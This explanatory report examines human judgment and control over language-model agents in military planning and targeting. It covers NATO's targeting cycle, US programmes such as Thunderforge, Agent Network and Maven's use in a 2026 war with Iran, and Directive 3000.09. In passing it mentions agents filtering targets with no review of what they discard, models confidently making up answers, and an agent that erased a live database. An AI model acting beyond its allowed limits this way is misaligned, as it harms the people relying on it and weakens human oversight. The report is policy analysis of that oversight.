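# Human judgment and control over language-model agents in military operations

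## What human judgment means in war, and what a language-model agent is

In law, diplomacy and military policy, "human judgment" means the part people play in deciding to use force. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how large that part must be once machines do some of the work, mostly about weapons that can find and strike targets by themselves. Armed forces are now turning to language-model agents. Such an agent is a language model (a program that produces text after training on a great deal of it) inside a larger program that lets it plan, use tools, keep a memory and act repeatedly towards a goal. An agent that never controls a weapon can still affect what a weapon hits, because staff officers use its output when they choose targets.

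International humanitarian law, which many armed forces call the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war whatever the technology. *Frequently asked questions* on military AI from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people affected by armed conflict, confirm that this law applies to AI in warfare. The ICRC includes weapons, cyber operations, intelligence analysis and decision-support systems in military AI, the last meaning software that supplies analysis, options or recommendations to a person who formally makes the decision.

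### One engagement

People who write rules on human judgment tend to picture an operator watching infrared video from a drone. A vehicle with the outline of a rocket launcher stands beside a farm track. The operator has to decide whether it is a launcher, whether anyone else is nearby, whether the available missile would also hit the farmhouse, and whether to fire now or wait. If a family walks into view, the operator can hold fire.

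An engagement is the use of a weapon against a particular target. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), positive identification means recognizing a target from its observed characteristics, with reasonable certainty about what it does and where it is. Target engagement authority is the doctrine's term for a commander's power to approve the engagement.

The scene is a good model for rule-writers because one person decides about one target at one moment, and a single act does the harm. Autonomous weapons remove that moment of decision. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that, once switched on, strike in response to sensor readings, so the user cannot know in advance exactly what they will hit, or when or where. Negotiators have therefore drafted their requirements around the missing decision. A United Nations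 expert group has done most of this work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, covers a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including through limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements.

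The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN meeting transcript. On 21 November, 128 countries agreed to two years of formal negotiations without committing to a binding result, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The wording may change in that time, but the focus on the engagement probably will not. In August, the ICRC urged states in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to keep both the definition of the weapon and the requirement that its "identification, selection and engagement functions" be predictable and reliable.

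### Where the person stands, and what the person is for

Military writers describe an operator as in, on, or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as the drone operator does. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, often work this way, and the ICRC notes that their operators can cancel or suspend an attack. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The US Congressional Research Service uses the phrase for weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Landmines also work this way, and the ICRC classes them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons.

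These labels describe a person's place in a decision, but not how much the person knows about it. An officer who has ten seconds and a coloured box on a screen is in the loop as fully as one who has studied the target for a week. People also use the vocabulary inconsistently. Just Security, a law and policy journal, complained in 2026 that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons, lethal autonomous weapons and the newer idea of "agentic warfare". The labels also apply to one action at a time, so a person can be in the loop for the last step of a task without having been involved in the forty before it.

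The Congressional Research Service (2024) reads the American standard, in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon. Human judgment in this sense does not require a person to operate the weapon manually. Diplomats and ethicists more often speak of "meaningful human control", the demand that people actually control the use of force, not just formally.

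The reason for wanting a person involved determines what that person must do to satisfy any of these phrases. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, sorts the reasons that scholars and officials give. (The "kill chain" is military slang for the sequence from finding a target to striking it.) The most obvious is safety, because the operator may notice that the supposed launcher is a fire engine. But if tests showed that software misidentified vehicles less often than tired operators do, a concern for safety alone would favour fewer human approvals.

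Responsibility is a separate reason to require human judgment. When a strike kills the wrong people, someone must answer for it. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) raised the erosion of accountability as one of the dangers of these weapons. A signature is not enough, because an investigator needs a person who knew what the decision involved and could have decided otherwise.

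Some people object to letting machines kill, no matter how accurate the machines are. *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric* (2024) calls ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software "a dehumanizing process". This objection is about human dignity and is strongest when the target is a person, which is why the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly.

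Lawful judgment is another reason for human control. Davidovic reports the view that only people can properly apply the laws of war, because the drafters wrote those laws for humans to carry out. Spoljaric asks how users can determine that an attack will not cause excessive civilian harm if they do not know what it will strike, or where or when. The last reason on Davidovic's list is institutional stability, which she explains least. She seems to mean that armed forces work through orders and reports, and that having a person with authority at each level keeps the chain of command intact and makes it less likely that a state will escalate a conflict by an act nobody ordered.

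Where a person should be involved depends on the reason for involving them. An engineer who tests the software months before a war may do more for safety than an operator with a few seconds to object. But the engineer can do nothing for dignity, if dignity requires someone to have considered the particular target, and little for lawful judgment, which depends on the facts on the day. Davidovic attributes much of the disagreement about where to put people to this difference in purpose. Officials who require a "human in the loop" without stating the purpose leave open what the human has to know, and when.

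### The targeting cycle

Before the drone operator looks at the screen, a staff has usually made a long series of choices in the targeting cycle, the process that runs from a commander's objective through finding, checking and striking targets to assessing the result. NATO divides this cycle into six phases.

In the first phase, the commander of the joint task force (a force drawn from more than one service) sets objectives and guidance. The commander chooses among broad target sets that the alliance's governing council has approved, and may name entities that are off limits. In the second phase, target development, analysts study the enemy as a system to identify which parts give it its capabilities and which individual objects matter to those parts. Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the evidence. A validation board, chaired by the commander or a delegate and supported by operations,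 intelligence and legal staff, then decides whether each target fits the commander's aims and the law. Valid targets go on a target list, or on a restricted list if special conditions apply, and protected objects go on a no-strike list.

In the third phase, specialists match targets to means. They consider what lawful action would produce the desired effect, which weapon suits it and what damage that weapon might do to the surroundings. In the fourth phase, the commander ranks the targets and approves the final list, which in NATO's system amounts to a formal order to engage them. The fifth phase turns the list into missions and includes the engagement itself. In the sixth, staff assess what the strike did, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again. Their findings inform the next round of targeting.

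An engagement against a planned target therefore depends on earlier decisions about which enemy system matters, which object belongs to it, which reports to believe, what to leave off the target list, which weapon to use and which targets take priority. NATO expects staffs to keep formal records of how they decide, especially in the second and fourth phases. Unexpected targets go through a faster process called dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. Someone still has to develop, validate and rank the target, but with less time for each step.

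Three basic duties of humanitarian law run through this process:

- Distinction: a force may direct its attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: a force may not carry out an attack if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates.
- Precautions: a force must do everything feasible to verify its targets, choose means and methods that avoid or reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

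The ICRC holds that these duties require human judgment about the particular context, and that the people who plan, decide upon or execute attacks cannot delegate the legal determination to a machine process. The word "excessive" helps to explain why. A program can estimate how many people live in a building, but no measurement settles how many deaths destroying a launcher would justify. The ICRC also counts planners among the people responsible, so the law already applies to more than the person who fires, including in phases of the cycle where no weapon is yet involved.

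### How a language-model agent works

The early phases consist largely of reading, comparing, sorting and ranking, which a language-model agent can do. The agent's model takes in text and produces text, and the program around the model turns some of that output into actions.

In an invented example, a brigade staff asks an agent system, in ordinary language, to find and rank the vehicles that supply an enemy artillery unit. The program passes this goal to the model with a description of the available tools, such as a search of drone footage, a store of intercepted radio messages and a map service. The model first outputs a plan to look for trucks near the guns, compare their movements with the intercepts and rank them by how much they seem to carry. It then outputs a tool call (a request in a format that the program can execute) to search for all trucks within 15 kilometres of the guns over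 three days. The program runs the search and adds the result, which engineers call an observation, to the model's input text. The search finds 400 trucks, so the model revises its plan to keep only those that stopped near the guns at night. The cycle of call, observation and revision repeats until the model outputs a statement that the goal is met or the program reaches a limit that its designers set.

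Memory works the same way. The program stores notes from earlier steps and tasks and adds them to the model's input when they seem relevant. Davidovic imagines an agent that marks an area as a low threat and, six hours later, raises its threat estimate because a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an ambush in its records.

A large task can also be split among several agents. One agent writes instructions for others, its sub-agents, and each runs its own cycle on one part of the work. In Davidovic's sketch of a system that merges battlefield data, the main model might write that "we are now tracking trucks in an off-grid area" and send that sentence to a component that reconciles sensor readings. If radar gives a truck's speed as 45 miles per hour and a camera gives 38, that component may treat the two readings as one truck. An older system would need a rule for each pair of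 sensors. Davidovic presents this as a likely design and concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in building such systems.

In the invented brigade, six sub-agents make thirty choices that affect the result, and each of these choices is a decision point. At the end, one officer sees a list of twelve vehicles and a request to approve it.

A munition that finds targets by sensor works differently. Before launch, engineers store a target profile in it, such as the shape or the infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. In flight, the munition compares its sensor readings with the profile and strikes if they match. It makes the same comparison each time. Testers can measure how often the comparison is wrong, and a commander can limit the area and the hours in which the munition searches for targets.

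The brigade's agent has no stored profile of "a vehicle that supplies this artillery unit". It forms a working definition during the task from the goal, the search results and the model's successive outputs. Because those outputs vary, a second run on the same data might use a different definition. The expert group's draft would bar an autonomous weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, but an agent routinely revises its plan. The agent also fires nothing, and the ICRC expressly excludes decision-support systems from its paper on autonomous weapons, so an analysis built on the moment of firing misses the agent's work entirely. The officer with the list is a human in the loop, as the drone operator was, but the operator judged a vehicle on a screen, while the officer judges the result of thirty choices that other parts of the system have already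 made. It is unclear how requirements written for one decision apply to a system that makes many.

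## What US forces have given language-model agents to do

US commands have bought, tested and in some cases used software that does parts of the invented brigade's work. Among the public sources, press releases and contracts show what officials or companies plan, reports of exercises show that a staff tried the software, and reports from campaigns show that a force used it, though often not how. Most accounts of language models in the 2026 war with Iran come from unnamed people who spoke to newspapers. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, uses "agent" loosely, for software that proposes options to commanders and for software that answers questions about a statute.

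### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the best-documented American attempt to put agents into war planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, gave Scale AI a prototype contract to lead it. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, Scale AI provides the agents, the defence company Anduril provides its Lattice software, which combines data from drones and other sensors, and Microsoft provides the language models. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* reports that Scale AI would also supply its own language models. The partners did not disclose the price.

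The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which direct US forces in those regions. To plan campaigns, their staffs gather target locations, readiness reports, transport timetables, bridge load limits and ammunition stock levels. Breaking Defense reports that these data are scattered across ageing systems that do not work together, so officers spend hundreds of hours collecting them before analysis starts.

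The military wanted software that could read and summarize this material, find patterns, and draft operations plans and orders. It also wanted automated wargames, in which the software plays out each course of action and compares the advantages, disadvantages and risks. The Defense Innovation Unit expected the first versions to help with campaign development, strategic assessment and allocating resources across a theatre. Resource allocation affects targeting, because a plan that sends most of the long-range missiles to one sector leaves staffs elsewhere with fewer weapons to choose from.

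The fullest public account of how the agents divide the work is an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Several agents critique a war plan in parallel across different military domains and flag weaknesses the human planners may have missed. Each agent can draw on several models. Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of public sector, said the agents then combine their analyses into a broader view for the planners. The developers also intend the system to query internal databases and run military simulations. Several agents may well catch errors that a single agent would miss, but they offer less protection if they rely on the same model or the same faulty database, because they may then repeat the same mistake and appear to confirm it.

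Officials and Scale AI have promised that people will stay in charge, without naming any step that a planner must approve. The Defense Innovation Unit asked in its solicitation for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment", and Scale AI promised tools "always under human oversight". In February 2025, before Scale AI received the award, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led Indo-Pacific Command, called AI "not a replacement for human decisions". He was talking about a language model that his headquarters already used, and Defense One quoted him in *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia*.

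Tadross said the design would move the operator from being "in the loop", which he equated with micromanaging a single process, to being "on the loop", applying strategic judgment to the options the agents generate. This differs slightly from the usual meaning of "on the loop", because Tadross's planner still makes a choice, though only from the agents' options.

Bryce Goodman, who led the programme for the Defense Innovation Unit, acknowledged that language models sometimes confidently make up answers. A model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Any officer who traced the route would notice that mistake, but the wrong load limit for a bridge would be much harder to catch.

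Indo-Pacific Command tested some of Thunderforge's functions in June 2025 in a tabletop exercise, in which staff work through a scenario without moving forces. The project was then still at an early stage. *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a January 2026 post on Scale AI's blog, still used the future tense, stating that agents "will be designed to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight" (Tadross and Jonker 2026). The post promoted a company white paper that urged the department to make prototypes a permanent part of its arsenal, so it is best read as a sales document.

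By autumn, Scale AI was advertising an eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, with claims of "real-world results" from both commands and a 36% cut in strategic and operational planning time. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that relayed Breaking Defense's item on the eBook, reports a narrower finding from tests by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". Planning teams completed mission analysis, an early step in which a staff works out what its orders require, 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. Speeding up that step does not shorten the whole process by the same proportion, and outsiders cannot check even the narrower claim without the tester's name or the number of teams.

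Thunderforge was therefore still active in late 2026, and planners at both commands had probably used it in some form. There is no public evidence that a commander has based a real operation on its output. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, did not mention Thunderforge in his testimony to a House subcommittee in May. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative that his office was developing with European Command, but gives no details beyond better decision-making and process automation.

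### The January 2026 strategy

Thunderforge began as one prototype for two commands. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to adopt AI faster. His memorandum, the Department of War (2026) AI strategy, created seven "Pace-Setting Projects", three of which directly concern agents. Agent Network would develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". GenAI.mil would give the department's three million personnel access to leading commercial models, and Enterprise Agents would produce a method for building and deploying agents for office work.

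Hegseth wanted a first demonstration of each project within six months. He also directed officials to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and to track deployment speed monthly. A new board could waive requirements not set by statute. He considered moving too slowly a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", in which a system's behaviour does not fully match what people want from it. The unclassified text does not specify any point at which a person must decide. The 30-day target makes testing harder because a result from one model is weak evidence about its replacement, which may arrive before testers have finished.

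GenAI.mil grew quickly, and Stanley reported in May that it had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 agents through a tool called Agent Factory. It had trained more than 30,000 people, about one for every forty users. The number of agents shows wide uptake but not what the agents do. Stanley's examples were querying the US Code (the compilation of federal statutes) and giving "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". Both could be done by simple assistants that look up text and answer questions but cannot plan or act. The legal guidance may still matter in targeting if an officer asks whether a strike is lawful and relies on the answer.

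An intelligence security official told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026) that many Pentagon offices were deploying agents and letting people build their own. The official was enthusiastic, but said that tracking each agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

The department has also offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people control unmanned vehicles in plain language. Such software would bring a language model closer to the weapon than planning software does. An order to search a valley for launchers leaves open which vehicle goes where, how long it stays and what counts as a launcher, and the software would have to settle some of this itself. The prize is not evidence that anyone can supply such software. Demand for such systems is likely to grow.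 Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced a command in September to speed the adoption of unmanned systems, which he aims to establish by October 2027.

### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, two weeks before Hegseth's six-month deadline, the department announced the launch of Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists Pacific Command (formerly Indo-Pacific Command), Southern Command and European Command as partners. The contractors are Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Officials told MeriTalk that the agents would also recommend courses of action and speed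 up work that staff now coordinate by hand.

The invented brigade's agent starts work when an officer gives it a goal, but an agent that scans continuously must also determine when a change in the data deserves a commander's attention. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and Stanley said it keeps human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". Both statements can be accurate if "select" means the commander's final choice. But if agents scan a thousand objects and present three, the software has rejected 997 before the commander chooses. The release does not explain who, if anyone, reviews such rejections.

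The launch has been announced, but the release puts testing and operational evaluation in the future. Defense One also reported doubts about whether the agents can do the work. Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive of the software company SAP, argued in July 2025 that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes, so it cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more computation than that. An agent can avoid part of this limit by passing a search or a calculation to ordinary software, so the objection applies most strongly to steps the model must do itself, such as weighing conflicting reports. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had seen such systems compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent erased a live database.

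The department's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that, for now, a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the US calls Operation Epic Fury. American forces used Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, which combines satellite, drone, radar and other data on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven's computer-vision models label possible targets in images, while its language models answer analysts' questions, search thousands of those detections for patterns and help develop courses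 of action. Users can also build assistants with access to military data and tools, using a component called Maven Agent Studio. When the war began, the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude, and US forces kept using it during the campaign.

News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) summarizes a *Washington Post* report that makes the most specific claims about targeting. Two people familiar with the process told the *Post* that Maven with Claude generated hundreds of possible targets during preparations for the war, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond, and Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a *Guardian* report that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning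 to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

These reports describe Maven as a whole. They do not establish whether Claude proposed the targets, ranked targets that other software had found, or summarized a list that analysts had already made. They also do not establish that Claude worked as an agent, planning and acting over many steps, rather than answering one question at a time. The evidence is therefore not enough to support the claim that a language model chose targets in Iran.

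Officials have confirmed the general picture but few details. Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. He said targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds" and that synchronizing targeting in the region had gone from weeks to hours. The two figures may measure different things, but he did not explain. He did not mention Claude or say what part language models played. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI helps process data in seconds while commanders keep the final decision, according to a summary in Ground News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in war against Iran*. In June a senior Pentagon official claimed that US forces had used Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia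 edildi* (2026).

The number of strikes does not show how carefully people checked the targets. About 1,000 strikes on the first day works out to one every 86 seconds, but staffs had been preparing for weeks and many people could have reviewed targets in parallel. The later strikes are more worrying. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 after one month, or more than 400 a day, and it seems unlikely that staffs had examined all of those targets before the war. Former officials told him that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Defense One (2026) warned in March that the push for speed threatened to overwhelm planners' ability to validate data. Neither report gives the time reviewers spent on each target or the number of proposed targets they rejected. The Pentagon is investigating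 a strike on a school in Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, and no public finding shows whether AI output contributed.

It is also unclear which model Maven uses now. Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would be available in Maven.

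The evidence is better for less lethal work. Ryan Samuelson, chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, told Vincent (2026) on the record, in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, that specialists working on the operations floor built about 33 applications inside Maven in the first two weeks. One searched State Department cables and summarized those likely to affect the command, such as cables about permission to fly over a country. Another summarized a day's movements and delays for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that had taken four or five people hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* adds that the team used a Palantir product that coordinates agents, and that about half the tools remain in use. The outlet found no second independent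 source for the number of applications. It also notes an earlier report, based on the same official, that agents assessed airfields after Spain blocked access.

Air Force Special Operations Command gave its software more freedom. Its head, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told senators in May that AI "bots" converted top-secret intelligence to the lower "secret" classification and sent it to aircrews in two or three seconds, a task that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes. Military Times' *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (2026) quotes him as saying that his team had put "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time". Conley did not say whether the bots used language models or how many aircraft they had saved. His account is consistent with the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop only if passing a threat warning to a crew is not a "critical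 operational decision", which is debatable because an incomplete warning could endanger the crew.

The table sets out what the public record supports for each programme.

| Programme | Task | What the agent may do alone | Where a person is said to decide | Status and quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Draft and critique war plans, run wargames | Analyse plans in parallel and combine the results | Planners review drafts and judge options | Tested in 2025. Later results come from Scale AI's marketing |
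| GenAI.mil agents | Office work, questions about law | Varies with the person who builds the agent | No general rule described | In wide use, on Stanley's testimony. Little detail on tasks |
| Vehicle-control prize | Control unmanned vehicles in plain language | Turn an order into instructions for vehicles | When giving the order | Announced. Shows demand only |
| Agent Network | Scan intelligence and present options | Search continuously and choose what to present | Commanders make "every decision" | Announced in June 2026, with testing still to come |
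| Maven with Claude | Support targeting in the Iran war | Propose and rank targets, but Claude's own part is unclear | Commanders make the final decision | Used in operations. Key details rest on unnamed sources |
| Transportation Command tools | Summarize cables and movements, assess airfields | Search, select and summarize | Staff and commander act on the summaries | Used in operations, on the word of one named official |
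| Special operations "bots" | Pass intelligence to aircrews | Convert and send intelligence in seconds | People supervise "on the loop" | Used in operations, on sworn or official testimony. May not involve language models |

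## Which human-judgment rule applies to a given agent

No single rule on human judgment covers an agent that drafts war plans, an agent that proposes targets and an agent that steers armed drones. The best-known American rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, applies only to weapon systems, so whether it governs a particular agent depends mainly on what the agent is connected to, and much less on how many choices the agent makes. Other texts apply more broadly, but they are mostly drafts, general principles or guidance, and few of them require a person to approve anything.

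### The standard in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in 2012, and the latest public version dates from 2023. It requires the armed services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate provision requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may use weapons).

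The standard mentions commanders as well as operators, and it concerns the use of force, which may include many engagements. A commander who sends a weapon into a defined area for two hours, knowing what it attacks and how it can fail, may therefore exercise the required judgment even if nobody sees each target before the weapon strikes.

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings. A ship's crew facing a missile has seconds to act, while a drone crew watching a parked truck may have an hour, so a fixed rule would suit one of them badly. But the term alone is rarely enough to show that a design falls short.

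The human-judgment rule constrains weapons mostly through its more specific duties. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. Its controls must make clear to trained operators which actions they perform, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain its technologies and data sources. This last duty would be hard to meet with a language model, because a log of tool calls records what an agent searched for but does not explain why the model ranked one truck above another.

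None of these duties requires a person in the loop for each strike. The directive allows for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, and sets out how they can be approved. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who cited the directive to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be what American forces do, but the directive does not require it. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no official statement that it had not.

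### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones by who selects the target. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the selected targets and time the shot, but the operator must decide which targets to engage. Since the directive defines an operator as a person, an agent cannot fill that role.

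A specific group could be one formation of tanks or one flotilla. The directive expressly excludes general classes, such as every tank of a certain model. When software turns plain language into instructions for armed drones, the drones' classification can therefore depend on the order. If an officer orders the software to destroy the three launchers beside a farm, a person has selected the targets, so the drones count as semi-autonomous weapons. If the officer orders it to destroy any launchers in the valley, the software selects the targets, so the drones count as autonomous weapons.

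A unit may not switch categories just by rewording its orders. Weapons that can work in both modes need the senior approval that the directive requires for autonomous weapons, and regional commanders must ensure that nobody uses a weapon outside the terms of its approval.

A delay between selecting a target and attacking it can also make it unclear which rule applies. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. A person selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for its individual tanks.

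The category also depends on how a force uses its equipment. Anduril's Altius drones can recognize and track targets by themselves and could plausibly count as autonomous. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, so in practice the drones appear to work as semi-autonomous weapons.

### Testing and senior approval

The directive requires realistic testing for both categories. Testers must check a weapon against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and look for unanticipated emergent behaviour (unintended conduct that appears only when the system runs). If engineers change the weapon after its first operational tests, further tests must confirm that its critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

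An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. They check that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that the department has tested it or, at the first stage, plans to. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

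Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested. They include semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacking equipment, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. If a language model helps drones select targets, replacing it may well be a substantial change to the algorithms, though the directive does not define how large a change must be to count. Two rounds of senior approval would be hard to complete within Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new commercial models.

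### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand or platforms that carry no weapons. The exclusions that matter most for language-model agents are those for cyberspace capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous, and for autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The directive therefore does not cover an agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network or, in most cases, software that plans a campaign or drafts a list of targets.

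Whether the directive covers software that lists targets can depend on where the software runs. The directive applies to software in a weapon that points out possible targets to an operator. An agent at a headquarters may do the same job, with more influence on the result, and not be covered because it isn't part of a weapon. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive's definitions classify planning agents and recommends that the department clarify this when it revises the directive.

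Suppose the officer in the invented brigade approves the list of twelve vehicles and a crew enters their positions into a semi-autonomous munition. The directive applies to the munition, so testers must have examined its sensors and the crew must have had training in its limits. The directive sets no requirements for the agent that reduced 400 trucks to twelve, so nobody has to measure how often it picks the wrong truck or show the officer which trucks it discarded.

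A lawyer might object that the munition is not semi-autonomous, because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and in the brigade the agent identified the vehicles. But the officer could have removed any vehicle from the list, and the twelve suggestions became targets only when a person approved them. The definition does not specify how much the person must know before an approval counts as a selection.

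### The American changes of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department an opportunity to settle such questions. Donald Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It ordered the secretary of war to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by late November, so outsiders can apply only the 2023 text. The department may have changed its policy privately, and the memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues.

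NSPM-11 contains no human-judgment standard of its own. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This resembles having a human on the loop. A person who monitors and corrects may have no chance to refuse an action before the system takes it, which matters far more for a strike than for a draft plan.

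The memorandum also orders officials to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems generally. That policy could cover planning and analysis software even if the weapons directive never does. NSPM-11 leaves responsibility with commanders and agency heads and, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, gives no such role to an outside regulator.

The joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April covers the staff work before a strike. The department has not released it, so its wording is known mainly from a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions". It also foresees AI that acts under human monitoring, and states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

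The doctrine uses "in the loop" more loosely than usual. Under its wording, the officer who gives the invented brigade's agent its goal might count as in the loop for having initiated the work, even if nobody approved anything afterwards.

The doctrine also warns staffs not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools their staffs use. The doctrine acknowledges that decisions made with AI need unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any.

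The Senate's version of the annual defence authorization bill would apply the directive's phrase to planning, according to NOTUS. It would bar the armed forces from planning attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not explain what those levels are. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the department to report incidents involving such weapons to Congress.

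The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it. In early October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still described the final act as unsettled. The clause will bind nobody unless Congress keeps it in the final act. It would then be harder to set aside than the directive, because Hegseth's January strategy lets a board waive requirements that do not come from statute. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, told NOTUS that he was less worried than others about a new revision, but that Congress could make a difference by legally protecting the human role.

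### The international texts

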